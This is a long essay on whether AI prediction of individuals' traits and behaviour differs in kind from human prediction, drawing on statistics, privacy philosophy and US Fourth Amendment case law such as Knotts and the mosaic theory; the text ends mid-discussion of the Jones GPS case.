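# When AI Prediction of Individuals Differs in Kind from Human Prediction

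## The claim and what it would take to refute it

Predicting an individual means working out something the predictor doesn't know about a particular person, such as an illness the person has not mentioned, the name behind an anonymous account, or whether the person will repay a loan. People have always made such predictions about one another. Lenders and insurers later made them with statistical formulas, and computers now make them by machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from many past examples. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can do much of this from ordinary writing. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether prediction by computer raises new concerns or only adds to old ones.

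One answer is the efficiency claim: AI prediction of individuals is human prediction made cheaper and faster, with no new kind of harm.

### The claim at its strongest

According to the efficiency claim, AI makes the same guesses about individuals that people already make, for a fraction of the cost, and nothing else has changed. A detective infers a man's trade from his boots. A doctor sees a tremor and suspects drink. A car dealer knows within a minute who will pay for the leather seats, and a wife orders for her husband while he is still parking. None of them asks permission, and it would be odd if they did. *Prediction Machines*, by the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, describes the rise of AI as a drop in the cost of prediction. The book's point is economic, not ethical, but the efficiency claim applies the same idea to predictions about individuals.

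American courts have reasoned similarly. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court considered a beeper, a small radio transmitter, that Minnesota officers had hidden in a drum of chloroform bound for a drug laboratory. The officers followed the drum by car, lost sight of it, and used the signal to find it again near a cabin in Wisconsin. The Court held that this was not a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, because officers following the whole way could have seen the drum arrive. "We have never equated police efficiency with unconstitutionality," the Court wrote. It also quoted an earlier ruling on telephone records, which held that replacing human operators with switching equipment did not change the result. The cabin's owner had warned that such reasoning would allow round-the-clock surveillance of any citizen. The justices put that question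 off until "dragnet-type" practices occurred, so the ruling on this single journey did not settle how the law applies when police can follow everybody.

Richard Posner, then a federal judge, went further in a 2005 newspaper column, which the law professor Daniel Solove quotes and criticizes on the blog TeachPrivacy. Posner argued that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy", because a computer is not sentient and its sifting keeps people from reading most private data. If he is right, a computer search invades privacy less than a search by a human investigator. Solove replies that Posner ignores how such collection gives a government power and discourages people from speaking freely, whether or not an officer reads any particular message.

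*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) offers another argument, this one from science. Mr. S is a 40-year-old smoker, and anyone who knows that smoking causes cancer can conclude that his risk is high. But researchers established the link from other people's records before he was born, and the same rule would have given a different answer if he had been a non-smoker. The rule describes a pattern in the population, and to treat its use as a privacy violation would be "to define science to be a privacy attack". The paper was written to defend the US Census Bureau's methods, not to address a dispute about AI, but much of what a machine infers about a person also comes from applying a population pattern to that person.

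Someone who holds the claim can agree that AI prediction does a great deal of damage. A blackmailer who uses AI to find a thousand secrets in an afternoon is worse than one who finds a single secret in a month, but both commit the same kind of wrong. Refuting the claim would therefore require showing a kind of harm that human prediction did not cause, rather than just more victims.

### Four tasks with one name

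"Prediction" covers at least four different jobs, and skill at one of them is poor evidence of skill at another.

Attribute inference is working out a fact about a person, such as health or income, that the person did not disclose. For example, coworkers might guess that a colleague is pregnant because she turned down wine at two parties in a row. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) gives two examples involving chatbots. In one, a model infers that a user who asks about software development is male. In the other, a model infers that a user in Nigeria who writes fluent English is in the United States. The second inference is wrong, but an advertiser could still act on it.

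Re-identification is linking an anonymous or pseudonymous record to a named person, as when a teacher recognises the handwriting on an unsigned note. It reveals whose record it is, and the harm usually comes from what else the record contains. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, by Dwork, Smith and colleagues, lists it separately from reconstruction (rebuilding hidden records from published statistics) and tracing (finding out whether a given person is in a dataset).

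Prediction ordinarily means forecasting future behaviour, as when a mother expects her son to miss the last bus. It can also mean forecasting a response to an intervention, as when she wonders whether he would catch the bus if she telephoned him at eleven. She may be hopeless at the second kind of forecast even if she is very good at the first.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, explain why these last two come apart. Someone who sees clouds and wonders about an umbrella needs only the chance of rain. Someone who considers a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Write X₀ for the decision, Y for the outcome and π for the payoff, which depends on both. The effect of the decision on the payoff is then

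dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀).

The first term is the direct benefit of the decision, and evaluating it requires predicting Y. For example, an umbrella is worth carrying only if it rains. The second term contains ∂Y/∂X₀, the change that the decision makes to the outcome, and evaluating it requires causal knowledge. This derivative is zero for umbrellas, because carrying one does not affect the rain. A rain dance has no direct benefit, so its value depends entirely on whether it causes rain. The paper's medical example is hip and knee replacement, where the benefit takes months to arrive, so a surgeon wants to know which patients will live long enough to enjoy it. That is a prediction problem, like the umbrella. Which of two arguments would persuade a frightened patient to have the operation is a causal question, like the rain dance, and a table of survival odds does not help answer it.

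### Scoring a prediction

The share of answers that are right can be a badly misleading score for comparing a machine with a detective, because it depends on the base rate, which is how common a trait or event is in the population. Precision and recall deal with this problem better. Precision is the share of a system's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds.

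The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) has a worked example. An agency gives lie-detector tests to 10,000 employees, of whom 20 are serious security violators, and sets the threshold to catch 16 of them. Even if its test is more accurate than polygraphs are likely to be in the field, the agency should expect to also flag about 1,600 honest employees. The right-hand column below applies the same error rates to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty.

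| | Employees | Suspects |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Guilty (base rate) | 20 (0.2%) | 5,000 (50%) |
| Guilty and flagged | 16 | 4,000 |
| Innocent but flagged | about 1,600 | about 800 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | about 1% | about 83% |

The test and its recall are the same in both columns, yet a flagged suspect is probably guilty, while a flagged employee is innocent about 99 times in 100. The test gives the right answer for about 84% of the employees. Clearing all of them without testing anyone would be right 99.8% of the time but would catch nobody. The agency can't solve this by moving the threshold, because a stricter setting catches more of the guilty but also accuses more of the innocent. Only a more accurate test reduces both errors at once. In *Surveillance Studies*, the sociologist Gary Marx (2015) describes an "inferential leap" from the past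 characteristics of a group to the future of one person. That inference is very weak when the trait is rare.

For traits that come in degrees, such as income or sociability, researchers usually report a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities move together, with 0 for no straight-line relation. Because correlations are hard to picture, Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) translate them into probabilities. The heights of fathers and sons correlate at about 0.4, which means that a father of above-average height has a 63% chance of having an above-average son, compared with 50% if the heights were unrelated. If both quantities follow the bell curve, the chance is ½ + arcsin(r)/π for a correlation of r, so a correlation of 0.2 gives about 56% and one of 0.8 about 80%. An accuracy of 56% is hardly better than guessing for someone who wants to understand one friend,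 but a company that makes a million such predictions would get about 60,000 more right than it would by tossing a coin.

None of these figures means much unless the researchers compute them on people whose data played no part in building the predictor. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with four imaginary people. Two are healthy and walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second; two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. A program that trains on some of them and then judges the others from walking speed will be right about half the time, because speed does not separate the sick from the healthy. But if the researchers record each person ten times and shuffle all forty records before splitting them into training and test data, the program scores 100%. The training data then include records of someone who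 walks at 0.4 metres per second, labelled "healthy", so the program can match that person's test records to the label. The researchers would be reporting its ability to re-identify people as an ability to diagnose them.

The right test depends on what the program is meant to predict. If it forecasts a known person from that person's own past, as a spouse does, developers can properly train it on earlier records and test it on later ones. Keeping the test people out of the training data does not fully prevent leakage. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* points out that information from those people still leaks in when developers keep adjusting a program after seeing its test results, and that the remedy is to isolate the test data from the beginning or run a pre-registered replication. With language models, the test people's posts may also already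 be in the training text.

### Ways to beat a human, and what each would prove

People who say that AI is "better" at prediction than humans often do not say whether they mean that it is more accurate, costs less, covers more people, remembers more or works faster. Profiling a stranger by hand from scattered posts takes expertise and is too laborious to do on a large scale, but language models can automate much of the work, according to *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025). That would be a gain in cost and coverage even if the model were somewhat worse than a good investigator. Memory is mostly a similar case, because a team of clerks could keep ten years of someone's letters if they were paid to. Speed is less clear. Paying for more investigators can produce an answer sooner, but no number of them could read the file in time to answer in the middle of a conversation.

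Any one of three differences would refute the efficiency claim. One is a difference in capability, which exists if the machine can predict something that no human could predict from the same information, even with unlimited time and money. To show this, researchers would have to give the same material to the machine and to the best human judges they could find, allow the judges ample time and money, and check both sets of predictions against the truth about people neither had encountered before. Beating hurried amateurs would only show that the machine is cheaper than an expert.

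What humans can do "at any price" should mean what human judgement can achieve with the help of notes, colleagues and reference books, not what people could do by executing the machine's program by hand. In principle, enough clerks with enough paper could carry out every step of a computer's calculation. If that counted, no machine could ever differ from humans in capability, and the efficiency claim would be true by definition and uninteresting.

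The check against the truth can also go wrong. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) criticise the belief that AI can infer "everything from everything", far beyond what Sherlock Holmes could deduce from clues. They argue that developers often fit a complicated idea to whatever data are convenient, which they call conceptual overfitting. For example, some software scores job applicants' employability from video interviews. If the software is tested against the marks that earlier interviewers gave, high accuracy shows that it can copy interviewers, not that it can predict who would do the job well.

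Machine prediction could differ in kind because of its scale, even if the machine is no cleverer than a private detective. A human could make each prediction, but making them about everyone with little effort produces harms that single predictions do not. The evidence has to come from comparing what people do and suffer when prediction covers a whole population with a time or place where it does not, because accuracy tests don't measure these effects. The harm also has to be more than the sum of many small ones. If one nosy neighbour in a town guesses who attends the addiction clinic, each guess may wrong one patient. If software makes the guess about every resident, and the residents know it, some who need the clinic will stay away, so the harm reaches people who never became patients. The effort of gathering facts about people used to prevent this. Lawyers use the term "practical obscurity"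 for the privacy people have when facts about them are accessible but hard to find and combine. A defender of the efficiency claim can answer that the town merely has more nosy neighbours, so the evidence has to show an effect that a few of them would not produce even on a small scale.

There is a difference in power if the predictor can foresee how a person will respond to its actions well enough to steer that person. This is the rain-dance task again, except that making a prediction can also cause it to come true. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a video site that predicts a visitor will like a clip, displays it prominently, and so makes the visitor more likely to watch. A traffic forecast can instead make itself false, because drivers crowd onto the road it said would be empty.

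Let ŷ be the prediction and y = R(ŷ) the outcome that follows once it is public, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Economists proved in the 1950s that if R is continuous, at least one prediction comes true after publication. The graph of R is an unbroken curve from the left side of a square to the right, so it must touch the diagonal, where outcome and prediction are equal. It may touch the diagonal more than once, in which case more than one prediction can come true. Suppose a lender who rates a borrower's risk of default at 10% offers cheap credit, and the true risk is then 10%, while a lender who rates the same borrower at 60% charges so much that the risk becomes 60%. Both predictions are accurate, so an accuracy score would not show that the choice between them changed the borrower's risk of default.

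Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two routes to a good score with a simple identity. Let Risk(θ, D) be the average error of a model θ on a population that behaves according to D, let D(φ) be behaviour under the present model φ, and let D(θ) be behaviour once θ has replaced it. The error of the new model in use is

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

A firm can shrink the first term by learning, which means understanding people as they are. It can also make the bracket negative by steering, or changing people until they fit the model better. *Performative Power* (2022) makes steering measurable as how much participants change in response to what a platform does.

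A large change in people's behavior does not prove that a system predicted how they would act. A shop that moves its "buy" button may change what millions of customers do without predicting anything about any one of them. An experiment on the difference in power therefore has to randomly assign some people to receive a message or offer the system picked for them individually, and others to receive one picked without personal data. The difference between the groups' responses measures what prediction adds. Good salespeople also predict how a customer will react, so a third group should receive whatever a skilled human would pick from the same facts.

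## Philosophical arguments for and against a difference in kind

### The argument from innocent inferences

A philosophical defence of the efficiency claim can start from one harmless guess and multiply it:

1. Inferring a fact about a person from public information wrongs no one.
2. A sum of acts that each wrong no one also wrongs no one.
3. So inferring facts about millions of people wrongs no one, and only later misuse of those facts can.

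The second premise is usually called additivity. If the argument works, a program that profiles a whole country does nothing worse than a shrewd neighbour does, and people should object only to the blackmailer or insurer who acts on the profile.

*Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (Mainz, 2022) defends a version of the premise about inference. Under Mainz's "Inference Principle", anyone who obtains information legitimately may draw any conclusion from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In Mainz's example, Jones tells his neighbour Tim, a data scientist, technical details about his pickup truck. Tim trains a model on public data, finds that owners of that truck mostly vote Republican, and concludes that Jones probably does too. Jones had wanted to keep how he votes from Tim. Mainz sees no step that could have violated Jones's right to privacy, because Jones volunteered the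 fact about the truck, the data were public and the inference was correct. The reasoning resembles Robert Nozick's theory of property, in which a distribution of goods is just if it arose by just steps from a just starting point. Mainz also relies on the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote in 1975 that simply knowing something about a man cannot violate his right to privacy, though looking at him or listening to him may.

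Mainz then considers Facebook, which can use people's posts to infer the politics of friends who have no account. Mainz argues that it makes "no principled difference" that Facebook does this to many people or is sometimes more accurate, because everybody draws such conclusions about friends of friends. The Inference Principle is narrower than the efficiency claim, though, and concerns only the right to privacy. Mainz allows that Facebook may act wrongly in how it uses its inferences. Prediction could also do a new kind of harm without violating anybody's right to privacy.

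Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, reject the premise about inference. They imagine Annabel, a famous actress who posts her DNA online to promote medical research, unaware that it reveals a rare disorder she has been hiding. A geneticist detects the disorder and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson argue that he violates her right to privacy, because people can waive a right only on purpose and Annabel did not mean to publish her diagnosis. They accept the awkward consequence that Sherlock Holmes would infringe her right if he met her at a party and set about deducing the disorder from her stories, even if he told nobody.

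Mainz replies that Tim would then have to put his fingers in his ears whenever Jones mentioned the truck. Rumbold and Wilson do excuse people from inferences they can't help drawing, such as a guest who tastes a friend's coq au vin and realises the friend did not spend the summer training as a chef. A company that builds a model to find pregnant customers has no such excuse, because nobody builds such a model involuntarily, but it would commit the same wrong as Holmes. If Rumbold and Wilson are right, the premise about inference is false for both humans and machines, so their argument does not by itself show a difference in kind.

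### Whether innocent acts add up to an innocent whole

Additivity is easier to attack. Suppose a lake can break down 100 barrels of waste a year, and each of a thousand households pours in one. Let h(n) be the harm done by n barrels. One barrel alone does no harm, so h(1) = 0, and if harms added up, a thousand barrels would do 1,000 × h(1) = 0. But a thousand barrels are more than the lake can break down, and the fish die. In Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a thousand torturers each press a button that increases a victim's pain by an amount too small to notice, and together they cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Each torturer could say in partial defense that others caused the rest of the pain, but a company that profiles a whole country makes every inference itself.

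Additivity also fails when one person follows another. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu hold that briefly tailing or staring at someone violates no right, and they ask how more time could create one. Lundgren (2021), in *Why Extending Actions Through Time Can Violate a Moral Right to Privacy*, answers with a case in which wind blows off a woman's clothes in the street. A passer-by does nothing wrong by seeing her for a moment, but he does wrong if he keeps staring. He learns more about her body, he may make her feel like an object, and by going out she implicitly agreed to be seen, not stared at. A defender of Persson and Savulescu can reply that the stare is wrong because of how the man behaves, not because of the information he gains, since he might have seen everything at first glance. That may be correct about privacy, but it gives up additivity, because the long stare was wrong even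 though a single second of looking would have been innocent.

The question about the passage of time resembles an ancient puzzle, the heap paradox. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, so a million grains are not a heap. The same argument can be made about following someone. If an hour of it is acceptable, and one more hour never makes the difference, then a year of it is acceptable. Philosophers disagree about where this reasoning goes wrong, but few accept the conclusion. A year of following someone is unlike an hour of it, even though nobody can name the hour at which it becomes an intrusion. Courts that accept the mosaic theory, which holds that permitted observations can together amount to an intrusion, still have to draw a line somewhere.

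The paradox removes an objection by showing that a difference can exist without a sharp boundary, but a defender of the efficiency claim can still say that a heap is just more sand. The lake is a better model of a difference in kind, because dead fish are not just more of what one barrel causes.

Lundgren's argument bears directly on a company that combines many facts about one person, as a stalker does. But a company may instead infer a single fact about each of ten million strangers, which does not amount to stalking any of them. Critics of that practice need to identify a harm like the one in the lake example, one that arises because the program makes predictions about so many people.

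### Contextual integrity

Critics who reject additivity must still explain what the extra wrong is. Most of their explanations require only moderately accurate predictions about very many people, and some get weaker as predictions improve.

In her theory of contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting in which it occurs. As Rumbold and Wilson summarise it, those norms depend on the type of information, the roles of its subject, sender and recipient, and the terms on which the sender shares it. If a patient tells her doctor in confidence how much she drinks, and the doctor tells the patient's employer, the second flow is wrong even though nobody stole the information. Nissenbaum denies that information is "up for grabs" just because someone disclosed it in public.

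In 2014 the British charity Samaritans launched Radar, an app that scanned the public tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user to signs of distress. Samaritans said privacy was "not an issue" because the tweets were public. Members of the public started a petition against the app, and the charity permanently withdrew it nine days after launch. People expect their followers to read their tweets, but not to receive automated reports on their mental health.

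The most serious objection is that norms change. If expectations determine which flows of information are appropriate, a company can make surveillance acceptable by continuing it until everyone expects it. In *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum answers that established norms deserve only the benefit of the doubt, and that people can still judge a new practice by whether it serves the purposes of the setting. Medical confidentiality, for example, encourages sick people to seek treatment, and that would still be a reason to protect it even if everyone had come to expect leaks.

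The theory of contextual integrity does not by itself set AI apart, because a doctor who gossips violates contextual integrity too. But norms about sharing information developed when some inferences were difficult. It did no harm for a shop to know what a customer bought when nobody could tell from her receipts that she was pregnant. Once a program can easily infer this for every customer, shops learn medical facts even though everyone has followed the old norms. This argument depends on scale rather than superhuman accuracy, since a cashier who guessed correctly about one customer would not change what shopping reveals about customers in general.

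### Domination by knowledge

The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if somebody else has unchecked power to interfere in their lives, even if that power goes unused, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Critics of prediction can make a similar complaint about a company that can work out people's debts, illnesses and weak moments when those people can work out almost nothing about the company. *Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2023) calls this ability "prediction power" and describes it as a new form of the imbalance in information between platform companies and society.

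In *Prophecy* (2026), a book on prediction from ancient oracles to AI, the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that the main promise of prediction is power over others rather than knowledge of the future, according to Penguin's page for the book. In a passage that Ethics Unwrapped reproduces, she calls surveillance and prediction "partners in crime in the struggle for power", because people who did not want to predict others' lives would have less interest in watching them. In her interview with McBrien and Patja (2026), *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz*, she says that a healthy democracy needs uncertainty. A government that could foresee every protest could stop each one before anybody gathered.

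But someone can know a lot about people without having power over them. Doctors know far more about their patients than the patients know about them, yet they do not dominate anyone as long as the law and their profession keep them in check. So the argument may support better checks on predictors instead of a ban on prediction. The wrong also existed before AI, since landlords and secret police dominated people through what they knew. But a secret police force needed many informers, who could refuse, lie or talk. Software removes that obstacle, and this difference comes from scale.

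Greater accuracy would strengthen the case for a difference in kind if it let a predictor steer people in ways no landlord could. Only experiments can establish whether it does.

### The incomputable self

In *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self* (2019), the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt argues that privacy must protect what is "uncountable, incalculable or incomputable" about a person. People form their identities in relation to others and to the technology around them, and those identities stay partly open. In slides for a talk that year, *Privacy as the Protection of the Incomputable Self*, she considers differential privacy, a mathematical technique that limits how much any one person's record can affect a published result. This makes re-identification harder but does not stop anyone from manipulating individuals. A company can learn a pattern from a million other people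 and use it on someone whose own record made no difference. Hildebrandt proposes "agonistic" machine learning, in which the people a system affects can contest its designers' choices.

WACC's *Temporal selves under siege* makes a related case for privacy as a "right to becoming". People build a life story by looking back at what they did and forward to what they hope to be, and while doing so they need some control over others' access to them.

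The idea that the self is incomputable faces a dilemma, because a program can't expose a part of a person that it can't compute, and any part it predicts correctly must be computable. The better defence is the moral argument that a profile, even a false one, can harm people by limiting what others offer them. A boy whose family has decided that he is lazy already suffers this harm. He can escape it by moving to a town where nobody has heard of him, unless every employer there buys the same profile. This version of the argument depends on how widely the profile is used and doesn't require it to be accurate.

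*Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), The Philosopher's review of Véliz's book, reports her more radical claim that statements about the future are not factual, which the reviewer interprets as neither true nor false. If she is right, a bank that forecasts a default has not discovered a fact about the borrower, whether or not the borrower later defaults. The reviewer objects that two plus two will still equal four tomorrow. Véliz could limit the claim to human choices. But attribute inference and re-identification mostly concern facts that already exist, such as a pregnancy or the name behind an account, and these can be discovered even if the future is open.

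### Treating a person as a statistic

Legal philosophers have long argued about cases like this one. A bus damages a car at night, and the only evidence of who owned the bus is that the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses in town. A civil claim normally only has to be more likely true than not, yet most people think Blue Bus should not have to pay on this evidence. They would probably accept the word of an eyewitness who is right 80% of the time.

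One explanation is that the witness's testimony depends on what happened. If the bus had been red, the witness would probably have said so, but Blue Bus would still have run 80% of the buses. A loan applicant rejected because 80% of similar people default could likewise complain that the calculation does not depend on anything he did. *Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security* offers a different explanation, based on Pettit's work. Trials put defendants at risk of harm, so the state must be disposed to guard against harming them wrongfully. It lacks that disposition if it relies on statistics that leave open the possibility that the defendant is innocent.

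In *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, Krauss (2022) argues instead that statistical evidence can be enough for a conviction or a finding of liability. One argument for this view is that a court that dismissed every claim like the one against Blue Bus would be wrong about 80% of them. Another is that the witness's reliability is also a statistic. The objection to statistical evidence applies equally to a loan officer with a printed table, so it does not distinguish AI from older methods. It also weakens as AI improves, because a model that uses a man's own letters and bank statements no longer relies only on the groups he belongs to.

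Some philosophers think that a belief alone can wrong someone. In "Doxastic Wronging" (2018), Mark Schroeder and Rima Basu imagine a recovering alcoholic who comes home sober from a reception where another guest spilled wine on his sleeve. His wife smells the wine and concludes that he has been drinking. Her evidence is good, but he may feel that she has wronged him by believing it. *Analogous Wrongs* (Schneider 2024) applies a similar idea to privacy. It compares privacy violations to direct discrimination and describes them as states of belief or knowledge that are wrongful because they rest on illicit reasons.

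Mainz doubts that thoughts alone can violate rights, and people can't simply choose what to believe. The efficiency claim has a further problem, because it is unclear whether a number in a database is a belief. If it isn't, a computer that scores a million borrowers commits less of this wrong than a suspicious bank manager does, much as Posner supposed.

### The right to be an exception

In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) base a proposed right on the complaint about statistics. Under this right, a decision-maker may not presume that a rule fits a particular person, even if the rule is highly accurate on average. Before harming someone, the decision-maker must take care to rule out that the person is an exception, and must take more care when the harm is greater. Cen and Raghavan compare this with *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), in which the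 US Supreme Court rejected automatic death sentences and required attention to the individual offender.

Their test has three parts. Individualization is how much relevant information about the person the rule uses. Uncertainty is how much doubt remains, including doubt that no information could remove. Harm determines how much doubt is tolerable. To show why individualization is not enough, they imagine someone deciding whether to lock up a newborn for life to prevent a future murder. The decision could draw on every fact available at birth and still be indefensible, because so much of what will shape the child has not happened yet.

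Cen and Raghavan concede that humans also judge by averages. They worry instead that one popular hiring program can reject the same good applicant everywhere, while human employers make more varied mistakes. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject one good applicant in five. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that a given good applicant loses all ten jobs is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same program, and it gives each of them the same answer, the chance is one in five. Good applicants average two wrongful rejections each in both cases, so a count of mistakes would not reveal this difference.

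This is among the clearest philosophical arguments for a difference in kind arising from scale, because the harm depends on how the mistakes are distributed, not on their number. The argument does not require superhuman accuracy, and a perfectly accurate program would make no such mistakes. The best reply is that employers who shared a prejudice have shut whole groups out of work without any software. But a shared program can shut out people who have nothing obvious in common and who may never realise they were rejected for the same reason. The reply does suggest a remedy, which is for employers to use different programs.

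Other parts of the argument are weaker. Uncertainty about the future limits human judges as much as it limits computers. Cen and Raghavan also wrote that most data-driven rules have fixed inputs, so they cannot consider an unexpected fact as a judge can. Large language models can now take in whatever an applicant writes, although they may not weigh it properly.

### Predictive privacy

Mühlhoff (2021) argues in *Predictive privacy* that the novelty lies in using information from many other people to make predictions about an individual. Around 2012, some American retailers were reported to be identifying pregnant customers from their purchases. The retailers had first studied customers who later bought baby products, then looked for the same early signs in others. A woman who had never told the retailer anything about her health could still receive advertisements for expectant mothers, because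 the retailer's program had been trained on the purchases of thousands of strangers without their knowledge.

On Mühlhoff's definition, a prediction violates someone's predictive privacy if it meets these conditions:

- it concerns sensitive information about that person;
- someone makes it without the person's knowledge or against their will;
- it relies on data about many other people;
- it leads to decisions that affect anyone's well-being or freedom.

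The prediction does not have to be correct. Mühlhoff is especially concerned about what he calls the prediction gap. A model may calculate that a customer has a 70% chance of being pregnant because 70% of similar customers were. The shop then treats her as pregnant, betting that she is not among the other 30%.

If strangers' data can expose a person, she can't protect herself by withholding her own. Munch and Mainz call such links between what some people share and what others can learn about someone else "privacy dependencies" (*The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*). Mühlhoff concludes that privacy is a collective matter, and that everyone who supplies data has a duty to help prevent its use against others.

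One objection is that people have always used information about strangers to learn about individuals. Doctors do this with Mr. S, the smoker, and insurers set premiums from mortality tables long before computers. Mühlhoff accepts that society must weigh predictive privacy against such useful knowledge. The definition also depends on how someone uses the prediction, which brings it close to the additivity argument's conclusion that only later misuse can wrong anyone. But the two sides disagree about what counts as misuse. Mühlhoff thinks it generally wrong to treat people on the basis of predictions, even reasonable ones, while a defender of the efficiency claim would object only to uses that would also be wrong if a human had made the guess.

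### A perfect prediction that nobody uses

Suppose a program correctly infers from a man's public posts that he has a serious illness. It stores the answer on a computer that nobody consults, and he never finds out. Has the program harmed him?

Those who say no can point out that his life goes exactly as it would have anyway. He has not become more guarded, and nobody treats him differently. On Thomson's view, even a person who read the answer would not violate any right just by knowing it. Persson and Savulescu give the example of an omniscient being, which does not seem to wrong people by knowing everything about them.

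Those who think a secret, unused prediction can wrong someone can compare it to a landlord who watches a tenant through a hidden camera and tells nobody. Most people would say that he wrongs her, even if she never suspects. The philosopher Lauritz Munch, whose work Mainz discusses, sees no good reason to treat a statistical inference differently from an X-ray device that reveals the same information. Mainz answers that they differ in how the information is obtained, because the X-ray device takes something a person had withheld, while the inference starts from facts the predictor obtained legitimately. In 2021, Mühlhoff defined a privacy violation as requiring a harmful decision, deliberately leaving unused predictions aside. The definition in Mühlhoff's 2023 abstract omits that condition, so a secret prediction would violate a person's privacy as soon as someone made it.

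The argument from domination also supports a yes, but only while the program's answer remains on the computer, where a new owner or a government could look it up. That power disappears if the program deletes the answer at once and nobody can recreate it.

Harming people makes their lives go worse, while wronging them may not. The deleted prediction does not harm the man in any ordinary sense, but it may still wrong him if Rumbold and Wilson are right about Holmes. In that case, a perceptive stranger who deliberately deduced the illness would wrong him in the same way, so perfect accuracy does not create a difference in kind on its own. Critics of the efficiency claim have a stronger case when predictions stay on file, when many institutions rely on the same ones, or when people change how they live because they know someone is making predictions about them.

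## How courts decide when many observations become a search

American judges have argued for decades over whether a series of innocent observations can add up to an intrusion. Most of their cases concern police officers following people, not computers predicting what people will do. But to decide those cases, the judges had to consider the idea behind the efficiency claim, that if something is permitted, doing it more efficiently is also permitted.

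### Secrets in small pieces

The mosaic theory began as an argument for government secrecy. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, and agencies have refused some requests by arguing that an enemy could combine a harmless document with others and deduce something dangerous. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), when it let the CIA withhold the names of people and institutions that had worked on its mind-control research. The legal scholar David Pozen traced the history of such cases in a 2005 article. He thought the argument basically sound but easy to abuse, since an agency can make it about almost any document and a judge can hardly prove it wrong. Orin Kerr's *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012) quotes a later article in which Pozen calls combining information in this way "a basic precept of intelligence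 gathering".

In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the Court used a similar argument to protect an individual. Journalists had asked the FBI for one man's "rap sheet", a list of his arrests and convictions. Each entry on such a list was already public in some courthouse or police station. The justices still let the FBI refuse, because they saw "a vast difference" between scattered records that take a diligent search to find and a computerized summary in one place. The summary would destroy a kind of privacy they called "practical obscurity".

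Practical obscurity protects people because their records are expensive to gather. No law stopped the journalists from visiting every courthouse in the country, and a reporter with enough money and time could have compiled the whole list. If the efficiency claim were right, the FBI would only have saved them money and time by releasing the rap sheets. But the case was about what the FBI could give to other people. The FBI had already compiled the rap sheets for its own use, and nobody asked the Court to stop that.

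### Reasonable expectations and third parties

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, is the main limit on what the government itself may find out. The police normally need a warrant to conduct a "search", and a magistrate may issue one only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. The police need no reason at all to do something that doesn't count as a search.

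The modern definition of a search comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which agents attached a listening device to a public telephone booth and recorded about 18 minutes of a man's calls. They had not trespassed on anything he owned, but the Court held that they had conducted a search. The police conduct a search when they intrude on a "reasonable expectation of privacy", meaning one that society is prepared to accept as reasonable.

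Under the third-party doctrine, people lose their reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to somebody else. The Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that a bank's customer had no such expectation in his cheques and deposit slips, because he took the risk that the bank would pass them on. It reached the same conclusion about dialled telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). Most of what companies now know about their customers is information the customers supplied or generated by using a service. Applied without exceptions, the doctrine would therefore let the police obtain without a warrant most of the data used in AI prediction.

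Courts also used to judge an investigation one step at a time, which Kerr calls the sequential approach. If an officer put a key into a front door and then opened the door, judges considered the two acts separately. They did the same if he moved a stereo to see its serial number and then wrote the number down. If no single step was a search, the investigation as a whole was not a search, however many steps it involved.

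### From one journey to a month

*Knotts*, the case of the beeper in the chloroform drum, fits this approach, because the officers learned only what anyone watching the public roads could have seen. A year later, in *United States v. Karo* (1984), the Court held that using a beeper to find out what was inside a private house was a search, because nobody in the street could have seen it.

The police later went much further with Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner in Washington, D.C., whom they suspected of selling cocaine. They attached a GPS tracker to the Jeep he drove. Their warrant required them to install it in Washington within ten days, but they installed it in Maryland on the eleventh day. For 28 days the tracker reported the Jeep's position every seven seconds whenever it was moving, accurate to between 50 and 100 feet. The resulting 2,000 pages of data helped connect Jones to a house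 that held 97 kilograms of cocaine and $850,000 in cash.

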